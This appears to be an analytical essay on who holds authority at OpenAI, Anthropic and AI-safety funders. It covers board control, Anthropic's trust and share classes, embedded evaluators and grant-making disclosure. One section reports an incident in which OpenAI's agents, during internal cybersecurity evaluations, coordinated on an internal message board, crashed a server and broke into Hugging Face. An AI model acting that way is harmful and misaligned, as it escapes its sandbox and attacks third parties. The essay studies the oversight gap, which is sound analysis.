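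Publishing who held the power to select recipients would have given excluded organisations somebody to ask, though it would not have settled who deserved access. Anthropic's current policy has no rule on who selects recipients. Under the nearest provision, the Responsible Scaling Officer checks that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy. By November 2026, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for access to a later version of Mythos. Rejected applicants would still want to know who decided, by what criteria, and whether anyone can reconsider the decision.

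### From May to July 2026

OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in during training and tests inside the company, with no release involved. It began with the odd traffic that engineers noticed in May. Not For Private Gain has compiled a chronology from OpenAI's disclosures and other public sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated start communicating on an internal message board |
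| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI, having patched the server, resumes cybersecurity evaluations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |

By the end, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

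The 27 June entry is the most important for a study of authority because it records that somebody considered stopping the evaluation and advised against it. The public does not know who received this advice, who could have rejected it, or whether the board's safety committee heard about any of it before the attack. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May when the agents were already using the message board, mentions an incident response plan and teams that can contain incidents, but it does not identify who can order a halt. The fictional lab's table had a similar gap in its row for stopping an agent.

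A clearer line of authority might not have helped, though, because a more senior person with the same information might well have agreed with the responders. Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, but that was harder to see in June than it is now from a table of five dates. A written record of the decision, with the evidence and reasons, would have been useful on 4 July, when the crash gave someone reason to revisit the decision. It would also let a reviewer distinguish a reasonable mistake from an ignored warning.

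### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to doing the same. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It gave employee-like access to six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

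OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

The announced terms cover access and publication, but not a right to stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues observed in October that independent evaluators could warn but not stop anything. METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but someone else has to act on the warning. The comparison with bank examiners therefore overstates METR's power, since an examiner reports to a regulator that can impose penalties.

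Even so, evaluators could answer questions that the frameworks leave open. An evaluator inside OpenAI on 27 June might have asked who had the authority to stop the evaluation and recorded the answer. The scope of the agreement and the length of delay the company may request would determine whether the public could read that answer in time. If a lab holds back a warning until after a launch, the warning can still help the board decide whether to withdraw the model, but outsiders will have lost the chance to object before the release.

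## Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic, and when could outsiders tell?

The power to choose a company's directors usually matters more than any power in its safety policy, because the directors hire the chief executive and approve the policy. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. At Anthropic, a trust elects four of the seven, and seven co-founders control the vote for the other three. The companies announced some of this themselves, and the rest came out through state attorneys general, a lawsuit, journalists and a stock market filing.

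### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and was supposed to put OpenAI's mission, that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, ahead of investors' returns. OpenAI explained this on its website. Outsiders could tell before November 2023 that the board could dismiss the chief executive and that Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on it.

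On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chair, and he resigned. Microsoft offered both men jobs and said it would hire colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. Within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of those four directors left the board.

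Nobody seriously disputed the board's formal authority to dismiss Altman, but the board could not make the dismissal last. This differs from Aghion and Tirole's model, in which superiors lose control because they know too little to overrule anyone. OpenAI's directors did overrule their chief executive, then found that they depended on his staff more than the reverse. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. An authority map would have correctly shown that the board could dismiss Altman, but it would have been a poor guide to what happened next.

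The board's power was not worthless, however. Altman returned without a seat on the board and accepted an investigation into what had happened.

The directors published very little. Their announcement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples. They may have had legal reasons for this, but employees had to decide whether to side with Altman, whom they knew, without being able to assess the accusation against him.

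The reasons emerged slowly, and mostly from sources other than OpenAI. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not the full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

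Helen Toner, the director who had checked the GPT-4 approvals, gave some examples in a podcast interview that May. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors. He had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. The public therefore learned of the most detailed record of the board's reasons about two years after the board fired Altman, through a lawsuit about something else.

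### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is registered. Attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object.

OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

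The foundation controls OpenAI through special rights to appoint every director of the company and remove them at any time. These rights do not depend on the size of its stake, so the foundation will keep them even if OpenAI issues more shares and the foundation's 26% stake shrinks.

The attorneys general published the terms on which they had agreed not to object. The main ones on control were these:

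| Condition | What it does |
|---|---|
| The foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors | Investors cannot vote in a board of their own |
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | They cannot justify a risky release by the profit it would bring |
| The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation | The company's board cannot abolish it |
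| The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, and may observe the company's board meetings | One person can see what the company's directors do without being one of them |
| Within a year, at least two foundation directors must have no seat on the company's board | The two boards cannot be almost identical |
| OpenAI gives the attorneys general notice of significant changes to its governance | They can object before a change takes effect |

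OpenAI had announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release. This was a company policy, which OpenAI could rewrite, until the agreements made it a condition set by two public officials.

The overlap between the boards is the weakest part of the arrangement. After Larry Summers resigned in November 2025, the foundation had eight directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, so in any foundation vote to remove the company's directors, seven of the eight voters would have been deciding whether to remove themselves.

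One advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing, whereas a separate foundation board would depend on what the company chose to tell it. But in Bovens's terms, an actor has to explain itself to a forum, and here the actor and the forum were mostly the same seven people. The condition about a second independent director, which fell due in October 2026, would improve this only slightly, because two outsiders on a board of eight can ask awkward questions but can't outvote the other six.

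The attorneys general are therefore the more independent forum. They can demand explanations and go to court, which the public cannot do under these agreements. In June, Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that OpenAI would ask to modify the terms.

### The Trust as Anthropic announced it

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has never had a nonprofit parent. In September 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued that the corporate form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to it. To fill that gap, the Trust would have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and would hold a special class of stock, Class T, whose only purpose was to elect and remove directors.

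*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the Trust's lawyers, explained that the Trust would elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The account also said that the company or a large enough group of long-standing stockholders could sue the trustees for neglecting their duties, but the public, for whose benefit the Trust exists, could not.

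Anthropic said in the announcement that, because the Trust was an experiment, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Anthropic did not disclose the size of that majority or publish the Trust Agreement, which contained the rules.

Critics focused on this gap. In May 2024, the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the worry that anyone who read the agreement would "immediately conclude that the Trust has no real power". The post added that the Trust might have been left too weak by accident, since it is hard to design a body that can act against people with enormous financial incentives. After Altman's return, nobody could assume that an AI company's real power structure matched its documents.

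The worry was reasonable, because outsiders could not tell from the announcement alone how secure the Trust was. It would be fairly secure if the threshold were 95% of the stock, but at 60% a handful of large investors might have been able to abolish it.

### The certificate of incorporation

Companies registered in Delaware must file a certificate of incorporation with the state, and anyone can order a copy. Anthropic amended its certificate in September 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) sets out the new terms. The board had seven seats. Common shareholders elected two, held by Dario and Daniela Amodei; preferred shareholders, mostly investors, elected one; and the Trust elected four.

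The certificate gave other shareholders no way to overrule the Trust. They could convert its special stock into ordinary shares only if the Trust agreed. But loops concluded that this did not fully answer the critics. Anthropic had said that stockholders could change the Trust, so the rule for doing so had to be in the unpublished Trust Agreement. The certificate also referred to a Voting Agreement, which was unpublished too and might have restricted whom the Trust could appoint.

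Earlier versions of the certificate also required either 61% of the directors or the investors' own director to approve certain matters listed in a confidential agreement. Even with a majority of three out of five directors (60%) or four out of seven (57%), the Trust's directors would have needed another director's support on those matters. The September version dropped this rule.

The Trust was also not using all its power. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had still not replaced him on 7 October. For about five months, the board had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, so the Trust lacked the majority it was entitled to. Under the certificate, the chief executive usually broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided a vote split along those lines. The certificate does not record who fills the seats, and loops learned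 of the vacancy from Kreps's LinkedIn page.

### What the stock market filing added

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially given the US Securities and Exchange Commission a draft registration statement, the document a company needs to sell shares to the public. Journalists learned of the most important planned change, extra votes for the founders, before it was made public. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported the change in August. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* later reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve it.

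The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), appeared on 26 October. It describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
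| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The general vote covers most questions that go to shareholders, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The founders' share wins that vote 50.1 to 49.9 even if every other shareholder opposes it. The seven founders who control the share are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority, so any four of them can direct it (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann is not a member, although Anthropic acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder.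 Someone who relied on the company's usual list of founders would have been wrong about who holds this power.

If a majority of the seven founders cannot agree, their share follows the split among Class A votes, so other shareholders have a real say only when the founders are divided. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). With three left, two of them could apparently still control the majority.

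Lichtenberg's figures also show that the co-founders' voting power far exceeds their ownership. Each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but would keep their 50.1% of the voting power after doing so. On a smaller scale, the filing's exhibits show that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

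The final prospectus followed in November. Based on it, Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trustees choose their successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee first. One of the Trust's four board seats needs additional approval, so the Trust can fill only three by itself, the same number as the founders.

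A listed company normally needs independent directors on its nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee. Having an independent trust thus allowed Anthropic to put an executive on the body that is told in advance who the next trustees will be. The committee only has to be told, and Zinner mentions no veto, but an authority map should show the connection.

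### Which suspicions were right?

The Trust has real power, contrary to its critics' worst fear. It can elect and remove a majority of the board, and its share does not expire.

Critics were right that someone else could overrule Anthropic's Trust, but who can do so has changed. Before the listing, according to Fortune, a large enough majority of investors could have ended the Trust, and in 2024 critics worried that Amazon and Google might use that power. Both companies now hold stock without general voting rights. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The critics seem to have overestimated the risk from investors and underestimated the risk from the people the Trust is supposed to check.

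How much this matters depends on how often employees would side with the trustees against the founders. OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023. Anthropic's employees might side with the trustees in a dispute over safety, particularly if the trustees explained themselves better than OpenAI's board did. But like OpenAI's staff, they own shares whose value could fall if the founders lost.

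The Trust has never had a public fight with the founders. As with the fictional head of safety who never used a veto, outsiders can't tell whether the Trust has had no reason to oppose them or is too weak or too friendly to do so.

Even good sources have described the Trust's powers differently. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the Trust opaque and said it could stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the filing's explicit terms, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice, though the special case in Anthropic's safety policy needs the Trust's approval.

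### The arguments over founder control

Anthropic argues that ordinary shareholders would push it towards quick profits when it needed to be cautious. A public benefit corporation may put safety first, but directors who do so can lose their seats if investors choose the board. The filing describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders and the Trust also check each other to some extent, since neither can elect the whole board. KSL reports that if the founders' share disappears, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace them all at once.

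Protection from investors does not guarantee good judgement, though. Wise rightly objects that public shareholders have to trust the founders' stewardship because their votes can't change it. But shareholders at least chose to buy, unlike the people who might be harmed by a dangerous model, and the Trust is the only body meant to represent those people.

Its membership therefore matters. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In October 2026, the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That is a fair description, but perhaps not a damning one, because trustees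 can get technical advice more easily than they can get the nerve to remove a popular chief executive. Still, trustees who cannot judge a safety argument themselves will depend on people who can, and at Anthropic many of those people work for the founders.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, of Harvard Law School, have a more general doubt about mission guardians who can override investors. According to Fortune's account of their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, only three companies have tried them. These are the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which ended up in open conflict with its parent company, Unilever; OpenAI, which had the crisis of 2023; and Anthropic. In none of these cases has a guardian been shown to win a serious dispute with the people who run or own the business, though three cases are too few to establish a failure rate.

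Going public gave some outsiders a new power. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purpose against profit, but only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, for a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, about 22,500 shares would meet the $2 million threshold. A pension fund or a wealthy critic could afford that, but might not win the case.

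### How the public found out

The two companies cannot be ranked by counting disclosures, because they had different things to disclose and different officials asked them for information. The table shows which source revealed each of the main powers.

| Power | When it began | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive | Before 2023 | OpenAI's own website |
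| OpenAI's staff, with Microsoft's help, could force the board to reverse a dismissal | No document granted it | The events of November 2023 |
| OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release | 2024 as company policy, October 2025 as a legal condition | OpenAI's announcement, then the attorneys general |
| Anthropic's stockholders could change the Trust without its consent | 2023 | Anthropic's announcement, without the threshold |
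| The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors | February 2026 | The certificate of incorporation |
| Anthropic's founders control the general vote | November 2026 | Press reports from August, then the October filing |
| The founders and employees can overrule the Trust | November 2026 | The October filing, on Mowshowitz's reading |

The filing was much more useful than Anthropic's earlier descriptions of itself, partly because investors can sue over false statements in a registration statement. But securities law exists to inform potential investors, and its timetable suits them. The regulator had a draft for nearly five months before the public filing, and the sale closed 25 days after that filing, on 20 November. An outsider who objected to the founders' 50.1% had little time to do so, and the shareholders' approval was already under way by then.

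OpenAI disclosed its conditions as soon as they took effect, but only because a charity was giving up part of its control over a valuable business and OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general. A private lab with no charity in its structure would not have faced those conditions, and it would not have had to publish a prospectus unless it sold shares to the public. Both companies could have published most of this information earlier. loops argued that Anthropic should release the Trust and Voting Agreements immediately instead of waiting for the listing.

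Now that Anthropic is listed, it must report a change of director or chief executive within four business days, so the public should no longer have to learn from LinkedIn about a vacancy like the one Kreps left. The trustees, who choose most of Anthropic's board, are not directors themselves, and the public may still depend on the company to announce when one joins or leaves. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment as a trustee on 9 July, but Lichtenberg says Bernanke joined in June. If both dates are right, he was a trustee for at least a week before the public knew.

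## What do foundations publish about who decides?

Foundations answer to fewer people than companies do. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the donor Cari Tuna calls this an advantage because philanthropists can back ideas that may take decades to show results, while governments have to justify their decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders. But it also means that a foundation often lacks what Bovens calls a forum. The state attorneys general who supervise American charities look mainly for misuse of money, and an unwise or unfair grant is usually legal. An applicant who wants to know who turned her down therefore depends mostly on what the foundation chooses to publish.

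### What US law makes public

A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company. In the United States, it must file a public tax form, Form 990-PF, every year. The form lists the trustees and their pay, the foundation's investments, and each grant with its recipient, purpose and amount.

The form does not show who approved a grant, who objected, or whether the trustees can overrule the staff. If a programme officer approved a grant above her limit, the form would list the grant but not her name or her limit, so nobody could detect the breach from it. A foundation that uses the calendar year can also extend its filing deadline to the following November, so a grant made in early January may not be reported for more than 22 months.

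Public charities have to disclose more about how they govern themselves than private foundations do. On Form 990, charities must state whether they keep minutes of board meetings and whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy. Form 990-PF, which private foundations file, has no equivalent section.

Donor-advised funds reveal less about who decides. A donor gives money to a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends grants. The sponsor legally owns the money and makes the final decision. It reports its grants in a single list that doesn't show which donor recommended each one, so a reader may learn that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid a research group $1 million but not whose advice it followed.

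The Foundation Practice Rating tries to measure what British foundations disclose voluntarily by grading 100 of them a year from A to D on diversity, accountability and transparency. Its researchers look at each foundation as an applicant would, using only what it has published. In the early rounds, foundations did best on transparency and worst on diversity. The rating uses "accountability" more broadly than Bovens does, and a foundation could probably get a good grade without revealing who can overrule its staff.

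### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* says the organisation was Good Ventures' "outsourced staff" for most of its history.

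Coefficient Giving publishes its steps for approving a grant in *Grantmaking Process*. An investigator usually gets senior staff to agree that a grant is worth exploring, then spends one to three months looking into it. The investigator's manager and senior leaders (the "approvers") decide whether to approve it conditionally. Finally, a separate body such as Good Ventures or the sponsor of a donor-advised fund carries out legal checks and makes the formal decision.

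More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone on to receive funding, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the body that makes the final check has formal authority, and those who give conditional approval have most of the real authority. The final check may still influence decisions, because approvers may avoid recommending grants that would fail it. But applicants can tell from the figure that conditional approval is the stage to worry about, and organisations rarely publish such useful information about their own procedures.

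The page does not name the approvers, and certain senior staff can recommend "discretionary" grants without the standard process. *Our Grantmaking So Far* (Toner, 2016) described the process, and a 2017 update added that senior staff had to support at least half of each programme officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to imagine supporting it if they knew more. The remaining 10%, or $2 million for an officer with $20 million a year, could go to grants that senior staff thought were mistakes, subject to basic checks.

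The Hewlett Foundation's *Grants* page lists grants only after the board has approved them. Readers can therefore see that the board is accountable for each grant, but not how closely the board reviewed it.

Tuna and Moskovitz have two kinds of power over Coefficient Giving. *Our Structure*, published by Coefficient Giving, shows that they hold two of the four seats on each of its two main boards, both of which Tuna chairs. They can also decline to fund what the staff recommend. In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Good Ventures stressed that it had made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and conceded that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, confirmed in a forum comment that the donors had not left it to the staff to weigh the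 costs and benefits.

The announcement was unusually clear about who had decided, but it did not name the sub-causes. Outsiders could infer some of them from a later comment by Berger, who wrote that Good Ventures was now open to funding work on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, and to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy.

### Conflicts that only colleagues can see

AI safety is a small field in which many funders and grantees know each other. Coefficient Giving publishes a summary of its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, under which investigators keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and others who might benefit from their grants. The legal team then recommends a remedy, ranging from informing the other approvers to taking the investigator off the grant. The Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) is stricter and bars anyone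 with a conflict from taking part in the decision.

Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* defends the flexible approach by arguing that ruling out every personal connection would mean losing some of the best grants. That is plausible, but outsiders can no longer see how the approach works in individual cases. Open Philanthropy included relationship disclosures in its public write-ups until August 2017. It then stopped doing so by default and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees.

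In 2017, before the change, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and disclosed that two OpenAI researchers lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, and that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of one of them. Readers could weigh these ties against the case for the grant. Under the later policy, Open Philanthropy would publish such a disclosure only if it made an exception.

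Some ties are still easy to find. Tuna sits on the board of GiveWell, which researches cost-effective charities, and GiveWell's chief executive sits on one of Coefficient Giving's boards. GiveWell (2017) explains that the two organisations have separate governing bodies and that it caps Coefficient Giving's and Good Ventures' support for its running costs at 20%. Coefficient Giving set aside a larger sum, $175 million in 2026, for grants that GiveWell recommends.

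Coefficient Giving also publishes fewer reasons for its grants than it once did. In 2016, Toner wrote that it shared more information than any other foundation she and her colleagues had seen, including why it made each grant and what might go wrong. By March 2017, it no longer wrote about every grant in detail. Its page on a $10.7 million grant to Redwood Research in 2022 gave only the amount, the duration and a one-sentence description of the grantee. It stopped publishing even these short summaries in mid-2025, according to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. The databases don't list refusals, but they still list the vast majority of grants, which matters because much of the money passes through donor-advised funds.

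### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes more about how it reached each figure. It organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. In 2025, twelve "recommenders" judged applications in three tracks, called Main, Fairness and Freedom. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of them, and the other three chose to stay anonymous.

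Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation. For example, a recommender might rate the first $100,000 for group X at 9 points, the second $100,000 for X at 4, and the first $100,000 for group Y at 6. Based on these ratings, she would split $200,000 equally between the groups, even though she prefers X. Tallinn makes similar estimates of the value of deferring to each recommender. Software combines all the estimates, and Tallinn can then make final adjustments.

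The results show which recommenders had the most influence. The three in the Freedom Track accounted for $13.99 million of the $34.33 million total, and the three in the Fairness Track for $1.8 million. The fund had expected between $2 million and $4 million from each track. The gap presumably reflects how much Tallinn deferred to each recommender, but the announcement does not include his estimates.

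Readers can also use the table to look for conflicts of interest. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were both Main Track recommenders. The institute was awarded $1,607,000, of which only $46,000 came from the Main Track. In an earlier round, recommenders could not fund an organisation if they had a conflict of interest. The figures are consistent with that rule, but they don't prove that Bourgon and Soares abstained from funding their own institute, because the table gives totals for each track rather than each person's choices.

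Disagreements are also partly visible. The Center for AI Safety had already received an advance grant of $433,911, but the full process arrived at only $289,000. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows what the fund would have recommended with more money. Manifold for Charity, which is not on the list of funded organisations, would have received $580,000 of an extra $5 million. This is close to publishing refusals, but it leaves out applicants whom nobody wanted to fund.

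### Two other funders

The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, pools donations, and a group of managers chooses the grants. Donors can stop giving but cannot veto a grant. The managers used to explain their reasoning in public payout reports, which *EA Funds has a public grants database* calls excellent but time-consuming. The database lists each grant's recipient, amount and project summary, but not which manager argued for it. EA Funds has become more open about conflicts of interest. *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public* records that EA Funds' policy was not public in March 2021 and that EA Funds shared a draft in January 2022. A later guide, *COI policies for grantmakers*, includes the policy among its examples.

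The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, could outspend all of these funders. In October 2025, it pledged $25 billion without identifying who would approve the grants. The money would initially go to health and to making society more resilient to AI. No outside donor has a veto, but most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, and most of its directors also sat on the company's board. If it paid researchers to test OpenAI's models, a damaging result could reduce its endowment. It therefore needs a published rule on who may decide such grants more than most foundations do.

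| Funder | Can a reader find who approves a grant? | What can the donor veto? | Conflicts of interest | Refusals or votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | The stages, but not the approvers' names | Good Ventures can decline any grant it would fund | Summary of the policy, few individual disclosures | Not published |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, with nine of twelve advisers named | Tallinn makes the final adjustments | No list of who stood aside | Totals by track, and some near misses |
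| Long-Term Future Fund | The managers as a group | Nothing, for an ordinary donor | Published policy | Not in the database |
| OpenAI Foundation | Not identified in the 2025 pledge | No outside donor | Directors shared with the company | Not covered by the 2025 pledge |

### The argument after FTX

Several of these funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Some members responded to the collapse by proposing reforms, including that the movement make its funding decisions collectively within five years.

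*The EA community does not own its donors' money*, a forum post from January 2023, opposed giving the community control over donors' money. It argued that a donor who takes a community's advice on some questions has not promised to hand over the money, that demanding control might drive away current and future donors, and that a panel of members would probably choose worse grants than full-time specialists. The post accepted that EA Funds, as a community project, could reasonably be more transparent and give the community more say.

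Moskovitz replied that he had seriously considered the idea but could not see how to define the electorate. Any membership rule seemed to let in people who would join just to control the money. Berger added that the usual moral case for democracy would support giving power to the wider public, not to a self-selected movement. Moskovitz also asked critics which foundations disclosed more than Open Philanthropy, and said that no others had forums dedicated to criticizing their grants in detail.

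These are good arguments against putting grants to a vote, but they don't justify leaving approvers unnamed, because donors can publish who exercises their powers without giving any of them up. Open Philanthropy may well have disclosed more than its peers, but that is a low standard because most foundations disclose so little. Tallinn's rounds show that a private donor can go further.

In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, published in June 2023, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, wrote that people outside the movement's core organisations often misunderstood how centralised it was (MacAskill, 2023). He said that nobody ran the movement as a whole. When something went wrong, there was often no one formally responsible, and no one responsible for making sure that somebody was. He wanted the core organisations to explain clearly and repeatedly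 what they did and did not take ownership of.

MacAskill thought the movement was about as centralised as a fairly decentralised religion. He also reported that Open Philanthropy supplied around 70% of the funding for building the movement. He listed 17 senior figures, all of whom had held posts at Open Philanthropy or senior posts at Effective Ventures, the charity that housed most of the core projects. One commenter thought these facts contradicted his conclusion and rated the movement's centralisation at perhaps 8 out of 10, arguing that a very small group held the power in practice, although no one was legally in charge. Another replied that the organisations set their own strategies and that Open Philanthropy did not use its money to dictate to them.

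MacAskill's example of the Global Challenges Project supports the second commenter, because its founders thought an established group was serving students badly, and Open Philanthropy paid them to compete with it. But Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas the following year supports the first. Grantees in those areas could set any strategy they liked and still lose their main funder through a decision they had no part in. A map of the movement would need to separate starting a project from financing a large one, since anyone could start a project but large ones usually depended on a single funder.

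Some of what MacAskill wanted has since happened. A forum post by lincolnq announced that he had left the board of Effective Ventures UK, as he had planned, after FTX-related conflicts had kept him out of significant board decisions. Effective Ventures also decided to turn its projects into independent organisations. Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz in 2025, so a proposal that Good Ventures refuses may still be funded. Outsiders have also improved the record. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) announced a site in February 2026 that combines the major funders' published data. The site makes grants easier to compare, but it cannot add the names and reasons that the funders leave out.

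### The Apache Software Foundation

The Apache Software Foundation is a charity that supports free software written largely by volunteers. It makes few grants, but it publishes the text its board uses to give a power to a particular person, which the AI safety funders mostly don't do. On 22 July 2026, the board passed *Establish the Office of Vice President, Responsible AI* (2026). The resolution is only two paragraphs long after its preamble, but it covers most of the questions in an authority map.

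| Question | Answer in the published minutes |
|---|---|
| Who created the office? | The board of directors |
| What is it for? | Setting and coordinating policies and good practice for the foundation's own use of AI, including models and agents |
| Who holds it? | Jeff Genender |
| Who directs the holder? | The board |
| How long does the appointment last? | Until death, resignation, retirement, removal or disqualification, or until a successor takes over |
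| How did the directors vote? | Unanimously, among those present |

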